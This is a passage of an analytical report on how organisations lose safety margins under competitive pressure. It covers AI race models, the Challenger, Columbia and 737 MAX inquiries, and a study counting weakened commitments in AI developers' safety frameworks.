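In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability. Each would gain as much from a first small cut in safety as it would lose, so both stay at total safety. If each team knows only its own capability, *K* is 2 and each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger team has a capability of 4/3 on average, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3. If both teams know both capabilities, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can keep a safety of only 0.4, which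 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance is 5/12, or about 42%.

Changing one number at a time shows how much each assumption matters.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Less enmity (0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
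| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Rivalry and crowding make the race more dangerous, and so does knowledge of how far along each team is. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. A developer that learns its rival is just behind gains a reason to cut precautions. In 2013 they thought teams didn't know where they stood, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now publish their models' test scores, which brings them closer to full information. Secrecy is not an obvious remedy, since it can also prevent the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

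These patterns have exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, disaster is less likely if the teams know each other's capability (67%) than if each knows only its own (78%). Adding teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

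### The ratchet

Armstrong and colleagues calculate only where the race ends, but they suggest that teams might get there by repeatedly cutting their safety a little in response to each other. We can work out the steps from their payoffs. Suppose two teams know nothing about their capabilities, µ and enmity are both 1, and both teams start at total safety. The first team does best by cutting its safety to 0.82. The second then does best at 0.70, the first responds with 0.62, and the second with 0.57. The cuts continue until both teams reach 0.50.

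Each team's chance of building a safe AI falls from 50% at the start to 25% at the end, because each still wins half the time but half of its wins are now disasters. Both teams would prefer to return to total safety, but neither can gain by returning alone. Anthropic's argument about developers that pause alone has the same structure.

This sequence differs from Dekker's drift, though the two would look alike from outside. The teams in the race know exactly what they are giving up, while drifting staff think they are still safe. Showing the teams their remaining margin would therefore not stop them. Stopping them would require an agreement or someone who can change their payoffs.

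### Changing the assumptions

Some conclusions of the race model depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI developers, such as that every precaution slows a team down. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that teams may have to be safe in some respects for their AI to work well in the real world. If teams recovered half the speed they lose to precautions because their systems were more reliable, the effect on the equilibrium would be the same as doubling µ. In the race that ended at a safety of 0.50, both teams would stay at total safety, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero.

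Whether this helps depends on the safeguard. Customers may value a model that follows instructions reliably, so a developer can recover some of what it spent on that. Protection against insider theft does little to improve the product, so the original assumption seems about right there.

The same reader proposed adding a government regulator. Suppose the regulator fines each team, whether or not it wins, in proportion to the precautions it skips, up to a quarter of the value of success for skipping them all. In the same race, safety then settles at 0.75 instead of 0.50, and doubling the fine raises it to 1. But the regulator has to see how careful each team is, and a developer that can declare its safeguards ready early can also hide what it has skipped.

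The race model assumes that cuts of the same size add the same risk. In the worked timeline at the start of this report, early cuts to the buffer added less risk than later ones, and that pattern makes the race worse. If the first cut adds unusually little risk, teams will make it even where the model predicts total safety, as it does for two ignorant teams with a µ of 2.

The model also assumes that a team bears the full harm of any disaster it causes. If someone used a company's AI model to make a weapon, the company would probably bear only part of the harm, and strangers would bear the rest. The company would then have less reason to be careful, and this problem would remain even if it had no competitors.

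Armstrong and colleagues built the original model without data. They did not measure enmity between real companies or how much a precaution slows development, and they assumed an even spread of capabilities for simplicity. The direction of an effect, such as more enmity leading to more risk, is therefore more believable than any percentage in the tables.

### Promises that stop paying

A developer may also break a promise when there is no ratchet between rivals. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called time inconsistency, in which a promise that was best to make in advance may no longer be best to keep when it falls due.

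In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government will be better off protecting the houses than letting them flood. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build.

A developer can face the same problem with a halt rule. Suppose it promises not to release a dangerous model until the safeguards are ready. If outsiders believe the promise, this is worth 5 units to the developer, because customers sign contracts and lawmakers leave it alone. The launch date arrives and the safeguards are late. Releasing on time would earn 10 units, but the developer expects to lose 3 through misuse, which leaves 7. Waiting would earn only 5, because rivals would take some of its customers. (All these payoffs are invented.)

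| | Waits for the safeguards | Releases on time |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believed the promise | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| No promise, or nobody believed it | 5 | 7 |

When it plans, the developer prefers making and keeping the promise, which is worth 10 units, to making no promise and releasing, which is worth 7. By the launch date, it already has the 5 units that trust brought, whatever it does next. Releasing would add 7 units and keeping the promise would add only 5, so it releases. Outsiders who can work this out won't believe the promise in the first place, so the developer ends up with 7 units, 3 fewer than if it could commit itself in advance to keeping the promise.

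In this example, nobody learned anything about the model or the safeguards between the promise and the launch, so the lost margin counts as erosion, even if the developer was sincere when it made the promise.

A large enough penalty can solve the problem. With a penalty of 3 units for breaking the promise, releasing early brings 9 and waiting brings 10, so the developer waits. If competition grows and waiting earns 3 units instead of 5, the total for waiting falls from 10 to 8, while releasing early still brings 9. The penalty that was sufficient when the developer wrote its framework is then too small when it decides whether to release.

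Reputation might work as well as a formal penalty, because a developer that breaks its promise now may not be believed at the next launch. In this model, it would gain 2 units once and then lose at least 3 at each later launch. That should be enough to deter a company that expects to operate for years, provided outsiders notice the broken promise. They may not notice if the developer only started its safeguard work late.

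Time inconsistency can also shrink a buffer month by month. In the worked timeline, the planned buffer is 6 months. Suppose the developer would lose 20 units if the threshold arrived before the safeguards, and gains 1.5 units for each month that engineers stay on the product before moving to safeguards. The first month of delay adds 0.8 units of expected loss, the second 1.1 and the third 1.4. The fourth would add 1.6, more than the developer would gain, so it moves the engineers after three months. By then half the buffer is gone, and the risk that the threshold arrives before the safeguards has risen from 7% to 23%.

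Suppose that a rival appears and a month on the product becomes worth 2 units. Giving up even the sixth month of the buffer adds slightly less than 2 units of risk, so the developer gives up the whole buffer and the risk reaches 50%. A one-third rise in the value of a month was enough to eliminate the remaining margin. The exact point at which this happens depends on the invented figures, but a buffer that looks stable under moderate pressure can disappear when the pressure rises a little.

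This calculation assumes that the developer, unlike Vaughan's engineers, knows the odds and chooses coldly.

### Why the models give no speed

We can't use any of these models to estimate how many weeks of buffer a real AI developer loses in a year. The race model doesn't include a unit of time, so a fall in safety from 1 to 0.82 could stand for a week of skipped tests or a year of missing security work. The ratchet could take one release or ten. The payoff table has only two dates, the promise and the launch.

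The system-dynamics simulations use months as their unit of time, but the distance to the boundary has no unit, and its rate of change depends on numbers the modellers chose. In the invented example above, the sixth excursion caused the accident. If the organisation had lowered its limit by 6 points each time instead of 3, the fourth would have caused it. Both versions show the same kind of drift, so a researcher who only checks that the pattern looks right can't tell which speed is correct.

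Researchers mostly cannot run experiments on safety margins. *Sociotechnical approaches to workplace safety* gives the example of an oil refinery, where nobody could cut staff and raise production step by step to see when it becomes unsafe. Laboratory studies avoid the danger but leave out much of what influences people at work. Deliberately weakening an AI developer's safeguards to measure the effect would be just as hard to justify.

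Researchers could instead observe developers' routine work, but the margin is difficult to measure even in ordinary software. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals, including effort and remaining margin, are shares of a whole, so standard anomaly detection can fail to distinguish a safe trade-off from a build-up of risk. For example, if a company that spends 20% of its working hours on safeguards doubles its total hours by hiring product staff, the safeguard share falls to 10% even though nobody has cut any safeguard work. Software also changes so often that a measure of the margin can go out of date before the rare failure it was meant to predict.

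Using dates avoids some of these difficulties. If a developer recorded how far it departed from its planned dates over several releases, a researcher could estimate how fast planned lead time shrinks and whether it shrinks faster when rivals are close.

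## Accident inquiries on deadlines and lost margins

Accident investigators can demand memos, test results and testimony that outside researchers rarely see, so they can sometimes date each step by which an organisation lost its margin. They did this after NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

### Challenger's seals

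The shuttle's two booster rockets were stacks of steel segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, kept the burning gas inside. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not expect hot gas to touch either ring, and the second was there in case the first failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced how NASA and Thiokol came to fly with damaged seals and no reliable backup.

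The first margin lost was the backup seal in the space shuttle's booster joints. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the second ring too loose to seal. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called the design unacceptable. In 1980 NASA still listed the joint as having a backup, but noted that nobody could verify the backup above about 40% of the motor's maximum pressure. Marshall stopped classifying the joint that way in December 1982. NASA's rules required the joint to survive one failure, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Two NASA officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied this. Many managers continued to assume that the second ring would work in all but the worst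 cases.

Meanwhile, hot gas was damaging the rings. The table gives the depth of the damage in thousandths of an inch.

| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | A first ring had lost 53 | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Two first rings had burned | Managers accepted that more damage was possible and kept flying |
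| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past first rings and heat reached a second ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring never sealed and lost 171; the second lost 32 | Marshall restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |
| October 1985 | Gas had again got past first rings | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
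| December 1985 | Thiokol was still looking for a fix | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem |

On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff marked the booster O-ring problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system. The Commission's chairman asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request to close it, why anyone would close a problem they were still trying to fix. "Because I was asked to do it," Russell said. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, testified that he had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake. Because of the entry, the launch restriction tied to the O-rings did not come up in the final reviews as an open problem.

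One of the safety checks was making the damage worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings could hide a bad seal, so NASA raised the pressure in two steps, from 50 pounds per square inch to 200. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and during launch hot gas shot through them at the rings. In the joints at the rocket nozzles, the share of flights with damage or leaks rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. NASA and Thiokol knew this and accepted it because the stronger test gave them more confidence that the first ring would seal.

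### The safety factor

Thiokol calculated that hot gas could burn away at most 90 thousandths of an inch of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 95 thousandths missing still sealed, and later tests raised that figure to 125. Managers called the difference a safety margin. After the accident, Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half", but its size depended on which two numbers he compared.

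| Damage | Damage at which a test ring still sealed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 53, the worst found in a joint between segments | 125 | 2.4 |
| 90, the predicted maximum | 125 | 1.4 |
| 90, the predicted maximum | 95 | 1.06 |
| 171, the worst found in a nozzle joint | 125 | 0.7 |

When NASA first accepted the damage in 1984, it relied on the margin in the third row, about 5%. The last row is for a different kind of joint. Thiokol had predicted a maximum of 90 for both kinds, but the nozzle ring lost nearly twice that. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have made him doubt the prediction for the other joints too. He replied that the prediction assumed the ring sealed, that this one never had, and that the stronger leak test would now catch such rings.

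In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, rejected the idea that a burned O-ring seal could have a safety factor. He compared the seal to a bridge. An engineer may build a bridge to hold three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than expected. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though two-thirds of the beam is intact, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The O-rings were not supposed to burn either, so the damage showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

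He also distrusted the formula behind the predictions. Engineers had fitted a curve to scattered data, and some points were twice the value the curve gave. If the predicted maximum of 90 was equally uncertain, the true figure could have been 180, well beyond what the tests had covered.

Feynman found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had loosened in a similar way. NASA seems to have first required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. The earliest cracks were found after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, so a factor of two would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds. NASA instead set the limit at 1,375 seconds. Officials could then argue that a crack was only a maintenance problem, since no blade had yet broken.

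When engineers can't keep up with the launch schedule, Richard Feynman concluded in his appendix to the Challenger report, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time." But he found that NASA had not loosened its standards for the software of the shuttle's main computers. A separate group tested every new version as a suspicious customer would, and the staff investigated the origin of each error the group found. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests to save money. NASA could still hold a standard under the same schedule where an independent group was responsible for testing.

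### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature at which NASA had flown. According to the Commission, in the telephone conference that followed, NASA asked engineer Roger Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he could not. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that NASA might have to wait until April. Another Marshall official said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

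Thiokol's managers went off the line to talk. One of them asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund then changed his mind. He testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol could not prove that with its data. The managers recommended launching, reasoning that the first ring could survive three times the worst damage seen so far and that the second ring would seal if the first did not, although NASA had stopped classifying the second ring as a backup three years earlier.

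The available data could have supported a stronger case for delay. The managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300.

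The measurements, waivers and signatures are on record, but people's motives are harder to establish. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave in to please a major customer, whereas the most senior of them testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Vaughan later argued that the earlier decisions had followed NASA's rules. The general schedule pressure is well documented. NASA was planning 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Commission noted that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. There is less evidence that this pressure determined any particular decision about the seals.

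To protect future margins, the Commission told NASA to set a flight rate "consistent with its resources" and to control late changes to cargo. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints this recommendation, which recognizes that a schedule can be unsafe. Asking engineers to be more careful while keeping the same launch dates would have left the pressure in place.

### Columbia's deadline

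Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, examined NASA's schedule as well as the foam.

The International Space Station was billions of dollars over budget, and NASA had promised to complete its core by launching a module called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the date. To meet it, NASA had to fly ten shuttle missions in less than sixteen months. Technical problems delayed several flights in 2002, but NASA kept the final date, so each delay used up part of the schedule's reserve. By December 2002 the reserve was gone, and planners were considering extra shifts and work on holidays. The late start in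 the worked timeline at the beginning of this report has a similar effect, but here the fixed date was a launch, and the lost months came out of the preparation for it.

NASA's original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle. But foam came off from the first flight onward, and staff gradually came to see the damage as something to repair between missions. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the foam that later hit Columbia. After earlier known losses from that spot, NASA had declared an "in-flight anomaly", which it had to resolve or explain before flying again. This time it gave engineers a lower-ranking assignment to study the problem, and extended the deadline until after Columbia's launch.

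While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The mission team's manager wrote in an e-mail that the reasoning for continuing to fly after the October foam strike had been "lousy". She was also helping to prepare the next shuttle flight, which a serious foam problem would have delayed.

The Board documented the deadline, the loss of the reserve and the weaker classification, but on how they were connected it concluded only that the deadline may have subtly influenced how managers handled the foam. Its comparison with Challenger, which draws heavily on Vaughan, is an interpretation.

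Like the Presidential Commission in 1986, the Board told NASA to match its flight schedule to its resources. It also recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. NASA headquarters would fund the group directly, and its members would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, so a programme manager who needed a waiver to meet a launch date would have to ask engineers who gained nothing from meeting it.

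NASA created such an authority in 2005 under its chief engineer, who appointed senior engineers to make these decisions. Under a new administrator, NASA soon reorganised it, and by 2007 the authority ran through the directors of NASA's field centres. Engineers could still appeal to someone above a programme manager. But the centres depend on the programmes for much of their work, so the new arrangement was less independent than the Board had recommended.

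The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and even at that rate it had about a two in three chance of completing 22 more safely.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces the 737 MAX to competition with Airbus, which had announced a more efficient version of its A320. Designing a new aircraft would have taken Boeing too long, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. If regulators accepted the result as a variant of the old model, airlines could avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. A US House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed such training.

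The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upward. Boeing later let it operate at lower speeds and move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing judged each change acceptable. It also persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

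The FAA had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. Barkett and colleagues recount that decades of mostly successful cooperation had come to replace independent checking, and that FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. A second MAX crashed in March 2019, before the fix was ready.

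The House committee documented the changes to the MCAS software, the Southwest contract and the regulator's dependence on Boeing. These findings can be read as normalization of deviance, but the fit is imperfect. Boeing expanded the software's authority during development, before any passenger flights could have reassured it about MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. Honest drift doesn't explain deception, which points toward the kind of calculating managers Vaughan looked for at NASA and didn't find.

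Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. Regulators also required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again, which removed the commercial reason for downplaying the software.

### A review of 33 studies

Three famous disasters can't show how common the pattern is. Nejc Sedlar and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance phenomenon*, searched four databases and found 33 papers that met their criteria, covering oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They coded the texts by theme and found that production pressure, organisational culture, growing familiarity with a risk and the absence of bad consequences kept recurring. They combined these themes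 into a framework, which they called preliminary and suggested testing on primary data.

Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector. That is fair as a description, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the review collected papers that apply the concept of normalization of deviance. Researchers who looked for drift in a refinery and found none would be less likely to write such a paper. The review also covers just 33 papers across five sectors, an average of fewer than seven per sector. It makes it more believable that rocket engineers are not unusually prone to drift, but it doesn't show how often organisations under pressure drift or how often drift ends in an accident.

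### Carrying the pattern to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues examine Challenger, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators had got used to handling small faults informally without reporting them. They draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier literature: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are at work in AI companies, and that a developer can therefore complete every step of its safety process and still drift toward disaster.

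The argument about prior success is the most convincing. A developer tests and releases a model, sees no catastrophe, and takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests were sound. Feynman objected to the same inference at NASA, where it had more support because successive flights used the same basic design.

The evidence for production pressure is thinner. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted "in a manner structurally identical to what occurred at NASA". People on the NASA call gave sworn testimony, but for AI companies the paper cites works such as the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, which contains no data, and it describes no meeting about a release. AI developers clearly compete, but how this affects who has to prove what just before a release remains a guess.

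The paper's evidence for structural secrecy is that safety researchers resigned and complained publicly that their companies put products first. Their complaints are evidence of disagreement, but they don't necessarily show that information failed to reach the top, since leaders may have heard the researchers' concerns and rejected them. At NASA, by contrast, the launch director and the two highest levels of management never learned of the engineers' objections, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

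The comparison with the FAA is partly apt because AI developers write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. But the FAA was once more independent, whereas AI developers have never had a comparable regulator, so the problem is more a lack of oversight than a weakening of it. California has increased oversight by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework.

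Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI is a more acute case because mechanisms that appeared singly in the historical disasters now appear together. But several appeared together in the shuttle programme before the Challenger disaster, when NASA had a demanding schedule, relied on earlier flights as evidence of safety and failed to pass warnings upward.

The authors acknowledge several limits. They chose the cases for their unusually full records, and write that the cases show how the dynamics operate, "not how often they end in failure." Such records exist because each case ended in disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 organisations loosen their standards under pressure and three of them have a catastrophe. Inquiries into those three would find loosened standards every time, even though only 3% of the organisations that loosened their standards had a catastrophe. To judge how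 dangerous the loosening was, a researcher would also need to know how often organisations that kept their standards had catastrophes.

They concede, too, that resignations and revised safety policies are consistent with drift but also with companies learning as they go. They propose to tell the two apart by checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which suggests learning, or a rival's move, which suggests normalization. This test is useful, but new information and rivals' moves will often arrive together, because a developer learns most about a new model's dangers in the weeks before release, when competition is also most intense. They also expect learning to qualify or strengthen thresholds, which is less safe to assume because new evidence can also justify a looser standard.

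AI companies know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but the Columbia accident suggests that this may not be enough. NASA had a detailed official account of how it had lost Challenger, and still came to accept foam strikes on the shuttle.

Barkett and colleagues recommend that a developer release a model in stages and move to the next stage only on positive evidence of safety. They also recommend that the people with the power to halt a release should not answer to those who want to ship it, which resembles the Columbia Board's technical authority. In an AI company, such a group would control the capability thresholds and safeguard standards, decide on every exception and have no stake in the release date. Deciding where to put the group is difficult. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators, but they also observe that the expertise needed to judge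 advanced models accumulates inside the companies that build them. An internal group would have the expertise, but the company's leaders could reorganise it, as NASA's leaders did with theirs within about two years.

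## Counting the changes in safety frameworks

Outsiders can compare successive versions of an AI company's safety framework, though they cannot demand its memos as accident investigators demanded NASA's. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute counted the changes between versions to find out whether developers weaken their commitments when they revise a framework, and whether a reader could tell from the developer's own account of the revision.

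Twelve developers published a safety framework after the Seoul summit, and Zhu collected every public version of their frameworks. Five of these developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) have never issued a second labelled version. The other seven made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve of these commitment by commitment. Anthropic had published redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, for five of the seven revisions that Zhu left out.

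### The coding rules

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer says what it will do, at any strength from "must" to "may". A description of practice, such as "we test every model", counts as the strongest kind. For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment appears only in a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. A commitment with no counterpart in the earlier version counts as an addition.

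The statistics include only material changes. A change is material if it alters the scope of a commitment, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list defines the scope, but dropping an example introduced by "for example" is not. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

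The result was 710 entries, of which 173 are additions and the rest are commitments from the earlier versions. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction. Otherwise it is silent. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

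strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In Google DeepMind's third framework, published in September 2025, for example, Zhu found 32 material changes from the previous version: 17 weakened, removed or relocated commitments, 7 strengthened ones and 8 additions. DeepMind's blog post, whose title began "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework", announced 8 of the changes, partly announced 11 and left out 13. The strict rate is therefore (13 + 11) ÷ 32, or 75%, and the lenient rate is 13 ÷ 32, or 41%. The 8 announced changes included none of the 17 weakened, removed or relocated commitments.

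### Thresholds that lost their numbers

One of the 17 changes concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In DeepMind's second framework, a model reached the first threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The third framework dropped the number and the years, and refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Zhu coded the change as partly announced because DeepMind said in its post that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions.

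The "2x" is a slightly awkward example because it followed "e.g.", and under Zhu's rules removing an illustration isn't necessarily a material change. Removing the 2020–2024 baseline matters more. If progress has already sped up when someone applies the test, "historical rates" could include the faster years.

Zhu also quotes, without comment, an edit that changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". A model that could double the pace of research would have reached the old threshold even if nobody had yet used it that way. Read literally, the new threshold applies only after the acceleration has happened, which leaves no time to prepare for it.

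xAI lost a number too. Until June 2026 it would accept a model for release only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The new version has a criterion for each risk "incorporating a margin of security", but gives no figure. An outsider could have checked the old criterion and can't check the new one. Still, the old one let through a model that lied 49% of the time, so it is possible to lose a number without losing much protection.

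### How the developers compare

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across the twelve revisions, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Developers loosened about 43% of all the commitments in the earlier versions, strengthened about 14% and left the rest materially unchanged.

| Revision | Existing commitments changed | Of which weakened, removed or relocated | Additions | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
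|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 57 | 47 (82%) | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 60 | 56 (93%) | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 32 | 30 (94%) | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind, September 2025 | 23 | 17 (74%) | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind, April 2026 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 13 | 9 (69%) | 8 | 86% | 62% |
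| Naver, July 2026 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 20 February 2025 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, August 2025 | 27 | 17 (63%) | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 | 4 | 1 (25%) | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, June 2026 | 34 | 24 (71%) | 10 | – | – |

(xAI has no rates because it published no account of any revision. The paper's own tables differ by one on the changes in DeepMind's 2025 revision.)

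In three revisions, fewer than half of the changes weakened the framework. DeepMind loosened most of what it changed in September 2025 and tightened most of what it changed seven months later, although the count doesn't show whether it restored the commitments it had loosened. Developers evidently don't always move in one direction, contrary to what a simple version of drift theory might suggest.

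The pattern also doesn't depend on one company. If any single developer is left out, the share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78%.

### Does the 75% hold up?

Zhu counts relocations as weakenings, although moving a promise to another document need not weaken it. Zhu found only eight of them, and without them the share of changes counted as weakenings is still 75%. The rule about mixed changes affects the share more. Excluding all 54 mixed changes lowers it to 70%, and counting them all as strengthenings lowers it to about 58%.

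The treatment of additions makes a much bigger difference. The 75% figure counts commitments that developers removed but not those they added. Including additions brings the total to about 480 material changes and lowers the share that weaken, remove or relocate a commitment to 48%. Another even-handed approach is to exclude both additions and removals. By that count, developers weakened 148 commitments and strengthened 54 in the eight revisions with a published account, so 73% of these changes were weakenings.

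Developers mostly loosened their existing promises, while adding nearly enough new ones to keep the totals level. A third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 framework, and without Meta the share with additions is 55%. An addition may also bind a company to little, because a sentence saying that it "may consider" something counts as a commitment.

The scale for the strength of an obligation also biases the count toward weakening. A commitment that starts at "must" is already at the top of the scale, so it can only move down, for example to "may". If first versions are written in firm language, even random edits would weaken more commitments than they strengthened on this measure. Commitments can still grow stronger in other ways, such as covering more models, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole imbalance.

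Every change also has the same weight. Anthropic's removal of its unilateral commitment to pause counted as much as Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six.

Zhu's study shows that commitments loosened but not whether launch pressure was the reason, which is its most important limitation for lead times. Zhu recorded the date of each version, but not how close that date was to a release or what the developer had recently learned.

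### What developers tell their readers

For the eight revisions with a published account, Zhu compared 392 material changes with what the developer had written. Readers could not fully identify 64% of the changes from these accounts (the strict rate), including 30% that the accounts did not indicate at all (the lenient rate). The other changes in that 64%, about a third of the total, were partly disclosed. Microsoft, for example, mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" in its changelog but did not say that reviews would become half as frequent.

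These rates depend on how finely one divides a document. If a company weakens three related promises and mentions only one, counting by promise gives two changes that readers would miss, while counting by section gives none. By section, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Companies that wrote longer accounts of their revisions didn't announce a much larger share of the changes. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to describe its February 2026 revision and announced 28 of 86 changes. DeepMind used 358 words in April 2026 and announced 14 of 27. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be confident of this. Prose announcements left out slightly more than itemised lists, but the difference could easily be chance.

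Redlines disclosed changes most completely. As a check, Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions and found five material changes, all of them marked. Anthropic's changelog and version history alone would have left two of the five unannounced or only partly announced. Even the redline did not show whether those two made the policy stronger or weaker.

This count misses changes that developers made without updating the version number. Zhu found nine files that had been replaced in this way. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted words from the scope statement in version 1.1 of its framework, which then no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

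Developers were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings went unannounced or only partly announced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen about 4% of the time if developers were equally open about both. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Developers mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when it was a weakening.

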